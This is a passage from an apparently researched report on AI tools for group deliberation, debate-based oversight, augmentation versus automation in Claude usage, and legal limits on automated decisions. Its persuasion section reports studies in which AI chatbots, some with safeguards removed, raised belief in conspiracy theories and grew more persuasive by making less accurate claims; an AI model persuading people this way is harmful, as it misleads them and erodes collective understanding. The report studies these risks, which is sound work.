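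compared with 0 if they work alone and 1 if the AI decides for both. Averaging the estimates of a thousand such pathologists would remove nearly all of their own errors but still leave 44% of the AI's. A hospital that wanted a truly independent second opinion would have to get it from someone who had not seen the AI's estimate.

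## Do AI tools for deliberation improve collective understanding of complex systems?

In a complex system, many parts interact and effects feed back on their causes, often after a delay. A disability office is a small example, and its own managers can misread it. When claims arrive faster than officers decide them, a backlog builds up and managers press officers to hurry. Hurried officers make more mistakes, and some of these return months later as appeals, which take up staff time and lengthen the backlog. Economies, epidemics and the climate are larger examples. Nobody sees the whole of such a system, so a society can understand it only if people pool what they know.

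People have trouble with even the simplest part of these systems, the stock. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as a backlog or the water in a bath, and it grows whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The students read a summary of how emissions affect the atmosphere, then sketched the emissions that would produce a given scenario, in which the concentration of carbon dioxide rises to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100.

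At the time, people emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide as oceans and plants removed. Suppose emissions are 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year and removal is 4 billion, and that every 2.1 billion tonnes left in the air adds one part per million. If emissions stop growing and stay at 8 billion, the concentration still rises by

(8 − 4) ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.9 parts per million a year.

If removal stays the same, emissions must fall by half before the concentration stops rising. But 84% of the students drew emissions paths that could not produce the scenario. Nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

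Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) found that well-educated people make the same mistake in much more familiar settings, and that trouble with reading graphs doesn't explain it. Many people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow. People who reason this way will expect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to stop rising as soon as emissions stop rising, so waiting to see how bad the warming gets will seem safe.

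Discussion could help, but that depends on what the group does with its members' opinions. Suppose five people come from a population in which 16% reason correctly about accumulation. A majority of the five will be right in only about 3% of such groups. At least one member will be right in

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%.

A tool that finds the middle of a group's opinion will nearly always miss the correct answer. A tool that gets the rest of the group to follow the reasoning of the member who is right could help more than half of the groups.

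### Agreement, satisfaction, accuracy and understanding

AI deliberation tools help a group exchange reasons, map disagreement or weigh evidence, but leave the decision to the group. Studies of these tools measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Agreement is how close the members' positions are. Satisfaction is how much they like the process or endorse its result. Accuracy is whether the group's conclusion is right. Understanding is whether members can explain how the system they are discussing works and predict what would happen if part of it changed.

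A group can have any of these without the others. Five students who all draw the same impossible emissions path agree, and may be pleased with how the discussion went. Someone who has memorised that emissions must fall by half is accurate about the climate, but she understands accumulation only if she can apply the idea elsewhere. For example, she should be able to say that the national debt keeps growing when the government cuts its deficit without eliminating it.

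### The Habermas Machine

The best-known deliberation tool is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has five steps:

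1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings. The counting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, the system writes revised versions, and members vote on them.

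In one experiment, an AI system and a randomly chosen participant each wrote statements for 75 groups, with a different participant in each group. The participants were offered a bonus for any statement their group preferred. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. These human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms an experienced mediator.

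Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. The gap widened by about eight percentage points after deliberation. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly one such switch for every five groups. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

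On average, the system gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%.

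All of this evidence is about agreement and satisfaction. The system learned to write statements that people would endorse, and it could not check facts. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. If a group of Sterman's students had used the system to discuss climate policy, it could have produced a clear, fair and popular statement that repeated their mistake. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the original design set aside the quality of information. It suggests adding an AI expert that participants can question, or letting participants attach notes to each other's factual claims.

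*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never proposed to steer discussion towards agreement. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024 by pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. Such a statement would help collective understanding by at least showing people what they disagree about. But the system selects the statement it predicts members will rank highest, and that will not always be an accurate description of their disagreement.

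### Opinion maps and notes that both sides accept

Polis, an online platform for large consultations, maps patterns of disagreement instead of writing one statement. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Software places people who vote alike close together and divides them into groups. For each statement, it then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement to find statements that every group supports.

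Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the proportions of each group that accept it. Suppose a consultation has one group of 700 people and another of 300. A statement that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second accept has 66% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 60% of each group accept has 60% support overall and scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, although an ordinary poll would rank the first higher. The method is good at finding common ground that a poll would miss, but it scores a shared mistake as highly as a shared truth. If 84% of each group wrongly thought that atmospheric carbon dioxide levels off when emissions do, that statement would score 0.71.

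Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that Polis relies on separate statements and votes, so it may lose the reasoning behind them. Language models can summarise that reasoning, though *Agora* (2026) describes concerns that they may misrepresent participants and give their operators too much power over interpretation. Participants' time is another limit, because they still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes removing this limit by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This moves from supporting human judgment towards replacing it, and a participant whose representative did all the arguing would learn only what she later read about the deliberation.

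Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar principle to misleading posts. Users write notes that add context, and other users rate whether a note is helpful. The system fits a simple model to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term accounts for the praise a note gets from people who share its slant. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is high after the model removes this effect, which in practice requires support from people who usually disagree with each other.

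AI programs have written some of these notes since 2025, subject to the same human vote. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues used a language model to combine several users' notes on a post, and a second model to pick the version that a varied set of raters would probably find helpful. Participants preferred these notes to the best existing ones about 75% of the time. The experiment measured how helpful people found the notes, which is a form of satisfaction. Support from both sides is some evidence that a note is true, because opponents have a reason to look for faults in it. It is weaker evidence when an AI has learned from millions of past ratings what raters will accept. Notes also correct one claim at a time, so someone could read a hundred accurate notes about the climate without learning how a stock accumulates.

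### AI facilitators in live discussions

Groups often fail because their members don't share what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has only part of the evidence and the group can find the best option only by combining it. These tasks have a right answer, so researchers can measure how accurate the group is.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback. The researchers divided the facts among the members so that the runner-up looked best to each of them. In some groups, an AI based on GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, drew out quiet members and kept a list of pros and cons. Those groups shared more information, but neither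 AI nor human facilitators had a significant effect on the final choice.

A newer trial had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 scored after each message how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus, and it intervened only if a score passed 70 out of 100. It was not told which candidate was best. Of the groups without GPT-5, 32.6% chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of the groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

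Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so their measure combines accuracy with agreement. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with the AI. If half of the unaided groups were unanimous, then about four-fifths of the aided groups were, and the share of unanimous groups that picked the right candidate rose only from about 65% to about 70%. Groups that received private messages also did as well as the others without clearly sharing more private information about the best candidate. The AI may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to agree on one answer, though not on a wrong one as often as critics of consensus might fear.

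The tasks also differed in whether group members initially disagreed. In the hiring task, each member's evidence favoured a different candidate, so the group had an obvious reason to compare evidence. In the city task, everyone started with the same wrong favourite, so there was no obvious reason to do so. Most misunderstandings of accumulation in complex systems are like the city task, in that people start with the same wrong answer. The newer AI was also more capable and timed its messages better, so the two trials can't show which difference was decisive.

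When a question has no right answer, a facilitator can change the outcome without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them, most often saying that the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. With an AI facilitator, some charities' shares changed by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which the AI influenced the result, so their satisfaction is a poor guide even to whether a discussion was fair.

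### Two AIs argue and a person decides

Another approach is to give people opposing arguments. In an AI debate, two equally capable systems defend different answers and a less capable judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate with 507 people as judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about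 the topic and half with a mistaken one.

| Arrangement for human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One AI argues for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Hearing both sides, but not just one, seems to help people give up a mistaken belief.

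The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and the judges in the main debate condition started below that. More than half of their gain only brought them up to 50%. There were about 90 of them, and a group that size guessing at random would score 57.6% or better about one time in eleven. The judges who heard a single AI started at 51%, so they had less room to improve. Debate may have made mistaken people doubt their beliefs without showing most of them which answer was right.

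Voting worked better than further discussion. Judges' accuracy hardly changed when they discussed the question after the debate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. A group could use its members' confidence to decide which of its conclusions to check.

Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three copies of one model with instilled beliefs, outnumbered judges that were right switched to the wrong answer during discussion 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges that were wrong switched to the right answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong than when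 they were right, which is another sign that variety helps.

GPT-5.2 was right far more often before any debate than people were after one, so on these topics, asking the AI would have been the better way to get an answer. This is limited evidence for replacing human judgment, because the models' training data may have contained the facts, and the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Debate is also meant for questions that no trusted judge can already answer.

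### Who has tested understanding?

Few trials measure understanding directly. Carro and colleagues came close by asking some judges about a related subtopic that the debate had not covered. Someone who has learned how a subject fits together should do better on such questions. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%, which is compatible with no learning.

Other researchers ask people how well they understand an issue. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people, in groups of three, discuss US policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. It supplied no arguments, and told people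 who wanted facts to look them up. Other participants answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with fuller reasons and more respect for counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which puts the average chatbot group ahead of about 62% of the video groups. The same AI model that had asked the questions also scored the discussions, so its scores might be biased towards the style it had encouraged, but Li and colleagues checked them against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages.

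Participants who used the chatbot also reported a deeper understanding of their opponents' reasoning. These reports are weak evidence because people tend to overrate how well they can explain things. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less confident that they understood it, and less extreme in their views. A tool that improves people's understanding might therefore lower their ratings of how well they understand, at least at first.

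The main trials measured the following outcomes. A dash marks one that the researchers did not report as a main result.

| Study | Agreement | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, 2024 | Rose | Preferred to human mediators | – | – |
| Alsobay and colleagues | – | Little change | No clear change | – |
| Córdova and colleagues | Rose | Higher with a shared AI than with private ones | Rose | – |
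| Parisi and colleagues | No clear change | Preferred to no facilitator | – | – |
| Carro and colleagues | – | – | Rose, from below chance | No clear gain on a related question |
| Li and colleagues | – | – | – | Self-reported gain |

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares people's views after a conversation with an AI to the results of Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced briefings and discuss them. Partisan polarisation fell in the polls but not after the AI conversations. This suggests that talking to a chatbot does not have all the effects of informed discussion, but it is only indirect evidence about understanding, because less polarised people do not necessarily understand a policy better.

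AI can also help people build models of a system. Sterman's field, system dynamics, uses causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to their effects. In *From text to map* (2024), Hosseinichimeh and colleagues had a language model draw these diagrams from written descriptions, and it found about 60% of the links that human modellers had identified. A missing link can reverse the conclusion people draw from a diagram. Without the arrow from hurried mistakes to later appeals, a diagram of the disability office would suggest that faster work always shortens the backlog. A group that checked the AI's draft against its own experience might notice the missing arrow, and would probably learn something from checking.

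AI can also help people forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to consult while they made forecasts, and their accuracy improved by roughly a quarter compared with people who had a weaker model that offered no predictions. An assistant designed to be overconfident also helped. Forecasters could have gained this accuracy by moving towards the AI's numbers without learning why those numbers were right.

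Researchers could run a better test of understanding at little cost. They could have groups discuss climate policy with or without a deliberation tool, then take the tool away and give each member Sterman's sketching task and a question about a stock they had not discussed, such as a backlog or a debt. If the tool improved understanding, members who had used it should do better on both than those who had not. This should hold even in groups where nobody was right at the start, which would show that the tool did more than spread what one member already knew.

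*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that seems well suited to such a test. As participants write, one AI asks about gaps in their reasoning and another maps their claims and evidence. A third adds each finished contribution to a shared map that keeps disagreements visible and links every claim to its author. This map is close to the shared structure of arguments that Engelbart imagined in 1962. The tool is still a concept, and the paper leaves measuring learning to future work.

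### Forethought's designs for rewarding honesty

Most deliberation tools help people who have already agreed to talk. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools for the information that everyone else reads. These are designs rather than tested systems, although early versions of some parts exist:

- Notes on any web content would extend Community Notes to the whole internet. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful.
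- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures and organisations on whether their factual claims matched the sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
- Tests of epistemic virtue would rank AI systems on qualities such as calibration and resistance to flattery.
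- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to the original evidence.

Cost is not the main obstacle. Forethought estimates that it would cost between one and ten cents to check a short post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Checking everything one person reads would be more expensive. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five AI checks of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each sentence, an hour of reading would take

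30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens,

which would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say in public. When people rarely notice lies, liars often benefit, so people lie more and nobody knows what to trust. If lies are likely to be exposed, people do better by being honest, and most public information becomes reliable, even for readers who never use the tools.

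The argument depends on how accurate the tools are. Suppose a company gains 10 by misleading the public and loses 40 if a tool flags its statement. Let p be the chance that the tool flags a misleading statement and q the chance that it flags an honest one. Honesty pays when

(p − q) × 40 > 10,

so p must exceed q by more than 25 percentage points. A tool that flags 30% of misleading statements and no honest ones passes this test. If it also flags 10% of honest statements, it fails, because honesty no longer offers enough protection. The penalty of 40 also assumes that many people see the flags and care about them. Forethought regards adoption and trust as harder problems than the technology, and it notes that unreliable sources would have a reason to discredit the tool or build a rival.

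These designs would also work less well on complex systems than on simple claims. Reliability tracking can score a prediction about next month's inflation within weeks, but it can't yet score one about the climate in 2100. A reader who uses provenance tracing to find accurate figures for emissions and removal may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. For questions like these, Forethought suggests other tools, such as forecasts and scenario planning on demand. They are untested too, but they at least encourage people to ask what effects a change would have.

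### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry that AI can make people feel they understand more while they understand less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe three illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, researchers who use an AI that predicts a phenomenon well think they understand the phenomenon better than they do. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every plausible hypothesis but consider only those AI can test. In an illusion of objectivity, they think an AI has no standpoint or includes all standpoints.

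Messeri and Crockett wrote about scientists and argued largely from earlier research on how people think, rather than from new experiments. But the illusions they describe apply easily to deliberation tools. A group with a polished statement from the Habermas Machine may think it has understood an issue. A group with an opinion map may overlook possibilities that nobody submitted. The people who trusted an AI facilitator while it changed how they divided money among charities seem to have had something like the third illusion. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who used a chatbot were also more confident, and their confidence was no lower when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

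One reply is that people overrated their understanding of zips and toilets long before AI existed, and that human experts can also give a false sense of completeness. On this view, we should compare a group using an AI tool with the same group without one, and a tool that makes people explain themselves could weaken the illusion of understanding. This is a fair defence of the chatbot that only asked questions, but a much weaker defence of tools that give people a finished summary.

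### Persuasion works in both directions

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This suggests that even people with entrenched beliefs respond to good evidence.

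A later study makes the result look less reassuring. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had more than 2,700 people talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They instructed the AI to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others. An AI with its safeguards removed was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version performed similarly. Participants also rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

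*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. People were responding to what looked like evidence, but they could not check it all. If a ten-minute conversation contains 20 claims and each takes three minutes to verify, checking them all takes an hour.

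These findings are a problem for any tool meant to improve a group's beliefs by supplying arguments. If people agree more after talking with an AI, they may have learned something, or the AI may have misled them all in the same way. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Costello and Hackenburg, treats such effects as a threat to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs.

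Defenders of deliberation tools can point to some of the same evidence. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed their effect. Accurate claims therefore have some advantage when developers require accuracy or when someone challenges false claims. Debates include an opponent who can do this. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single AI advocate produced no net change in accuracy, while two opposing advocates improved it. A chatbot that only asks questions makes few claims that could mislead anyone, though its choice of questions can still steer people.

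These safeguards protect only people whose tools have them. A campaign that wants to mislead voters won't tell its chatbot to be accurate or invite an opponent into the conversation. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that the effects could reinforce themselves, because people who reason well can recognise good tools and improve them, while people who reason badly may trust a poor tool and become unable to see its flaws. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, AI will also do more of the work of building such tools, so anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to make strong ones quickly.

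A community can partly avoid this circularity by testing tools on problems whose answers it already knows. For example, anyone can check with simple arithmetic whether a bath will overflow, so even satisfied users can see that a tool has failed if it leaves people worse at such problems.

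## Does decision support stay support in practice and in law?

A disability office can buy software that recommends rulings and find two years later that the software in effect makes them, though nobody has changed the program. Records of how people use AI give a rough idea of how common this shift is, and several laws are meant to prevent it.

### How people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models into augmented and automated use. Its January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), uses a sample of a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, from one week in November 2025. A Claude model assigned each conversation to one of five types.

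| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automated |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automated |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmented |
| Task iteration | Works on a task with Claude over several rounds | Augmented |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmented |

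Augmented use was ahead at the start of 2025, fell slightly behind in the summer and then recovered. A few per cent of conversations fit none of the types.

| Claude.ai | Augmented | Automated | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic reported in the next edition that the augmented share rose slightly again in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) summarised the January edition as showing that AI mostly helps people do their jobs. Augmentation's lead over automation, 52% to 45%, is weak support for "mostly", and Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, because the automated share was still higher in November than at the start of the year.

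Small changes in these figures are hard to interpret. Between August and November, Anthropic switched the model that does the sorting from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It describes the effect of such switches as modest, but a five-point change is small enough that the switch could explain it. Anthropic had also added features such as persistent memory, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer.

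Many businesses build Claude into their own software through a programming interface (API). In November 2025, about three-quarters of this traffic was automated, and 64% was directive. Part of the gap with Claude.ai comes from the data, because Anthropic could see only single requests and replies on the API. If a programmer went back and forth with Claude ten times, Anthropic would see ten unconnected requests, and each might look like an order. The automated share of API traffic fell sharply in February 2026. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made up a large part of the traffic. It splits a job into many small requests, so the fall may partly reflect how the model used to sort the traffic classifies those requests.

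Work also moves between the two services. Anthropic found that coding tasks were leaving Claude.ai, where people had done them collaboratively, for more automated use on the API. Suppose 100 tasks start on Claude.ai, where 52% are augmented, and 20 of them with the same mix move to the API, where only 25% are. The augmented share on Claude.ai stays at 52%, but across all 100 tasks it falls to

0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 47%.

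A stable figure for the chat service is therefore compatible with growing automation overall.

### Augmented use can involve very little thought

The five types describe the form of a conversation, and the data don't show what the user does before or after it. The types are therefore weak evidence of whether the user formed a judgment. If an officer asks Claude to explain whether a claimant's back injury rules out desk work and accepts the reply without scrutiny, her conversation counts as learning, and so as augmented use, though by the definition used here the AI has replaced her judgment. If she reads the file, decides the claim and then tells Claude to translate her letter into Spanish, the conversation counts as automated.

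Anthropic measures how automated people's use of Claude is separately from how much decision-making they hand to it, which it rates on an autonomy scale from 1 to 5. It gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In November 2025, people on Claude.ai gave the model more autonomy on average than API customers did, even though their use was much less automated. Ranking the two groups by their share of automated use would therefore have given the wrong order for delegated judgment.

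Results on the autonomy scale give some support to the argument that tools tend to become agents. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat service and Cowork, another of its products. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Claude Sonnet models, so the product probably matters more than the model. But people may choose Claude Code for work they already want to hand off.

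Experience with AI, by contrast, seems to reduce delegation. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer one-off orders and went back and forth with the AI on more tasks than newer users did. Anthropic had guessed a year before that experienced users would automate more. The finding is some evidence against the idea that everyone delegates more with practice, but early adopters differ from later ones, and people who disliked the results may have left.

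Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their recent sessions. About 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily said so as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments can't rule out a loss of skill. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot, for example, had not noticed their loss. A more direct test would be to plant known mistakes in the drafts given to consenting users and count how many they correct.

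### A company whose agents work more hours than its staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company uses AI agents for nearly everything. By August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the ratio excludes agents that run entirely by themselves, and the study drew on usage records, output measures, staff surveys and 17 interviews.

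Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) gives the figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. They are based on 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The last column, added here, shows how much an employee could read in eight hours a week.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share readable in eight hours |
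|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

For non-technical staff as a whole, reading everything would take half the working week. For an engineer, it would take more than the 168 hours in a week. Checking whether a contract clause or a line of code is right would take longer than reading it, because the reader has to stop and think.

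Nobody needs to read everything a coding agent writes. Much of it is intermediate work, and an engineer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. Checking is harder for lawyers and accountants, who have no such test for a contract or a judgment about how to book a payment. Their departments produce far less text per person, but it probably needs closer reading.

Agents could save people's time by asking for help only when it matters. At Anthropic they do this badly. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with the equivalent of opening a juice box as urgently as with the equivalent of a bleeding finger, so reviewers have to spend time looking at every request to find the serious ones.

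The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Without these waits, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time, so a manager who cares about speed has a strong reason to let agents proceed without approval. Hochstein points out, though, that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so a company could reasonably let its agents wait.

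Employees have responded by managing agents instead of reading everything. They write specifications for groups of agents, have one agent review another's output, and build tools that show what the agents are doing. The share of their interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown and partly, it seems, because people now spend more time on coordination and decisions. This looks like the division of labour Licklider wanted, except that he expected people to evaluate the results.

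Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Junior staff made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors, the people able to check the agents. Anthropic itself has not stopped hiring juniors. It tripled in size over the past year while the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, so if the technical departments grew as fast as the rest, they employ about twice as many juniors as before.

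Anthropic sells the product it studied, and its staff feel pressure to use Claude for everything, so results at other companies may be quite different. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. This doubt applies less to the reading times than to the productivity claims, because the reading times are calculated from word counts and don't reflect well on a company that advocates human oversight.

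### What a reviewer can do with limited time

Suppose a disability office issues 10,000 AI rulings a week, 500 of them wrong, and its officers have time to review 1,000. They notice 80% of the mistakes in the rulings they review. If they pick rulings at random, they will see about 50 of the wrong ones and catch 40, or 8% of all the mistakes. If the AI can point them to the 1,000 most doubtful rulings, and these include 300 of the wrong ones, they will catch 240, or 48%. Good calibration lets the officers catch six times as many mistakes in the same time, but most claimants with a wrong ruling still get no help.

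Random review is much better at finding faults that recur. Suppose the AI misreads one kind of scan, and this spoils 1% of all rulings. If officers review only 300 rulings at random, the chance that they catch at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^300 ≈ 91%.

One case may be enough to reveal the fault, and correcting the fault would protect everyone it affects. If the AI misreads these scans with high confidence, officers who review only low-confidence rulings will never see those errors. An office therefore needs to review a random sample as well as the low-confidence rulings, and to give somebody the authority to fix the faults found in the sample.

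Adding an AI reviewer lets the same number of people oversee more cases, and it may catch many mistakes. It is less reliable at catching mistakes that both systems tend to make, and different language models often make the same ones. People could estimate how often both systems are wrong together by judging a random sample of cases without seeing either AI's answer.

### Where the law draws the line

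European law separates decision support from replacement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

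Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the oversight is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A signature alone is not enough, because any organisation could then avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign. If an officer approves forty automated rulings in a morning without opening a file, those decisions still fall under Article 22.

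The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the score, because the lender doesn't know how it works and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

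The ruling moves the legal line close to this report's definition of replacement, because the line depends on how far a person relies on the output, not on who acts last. But reliance is hard to prove. Suppose an AI advisor is right on 98% of claims. One officer reads every file and departs from the advice only in the 2% of cases where it is wrong. Another follows the advice every time without opening a file. Their decisions agree in 98% of cases, so a court that looked only at how often staff follow the advice could hardly tell them apart. It would have to ask how long each officer spent, which documents she opened and what reasons she could give.

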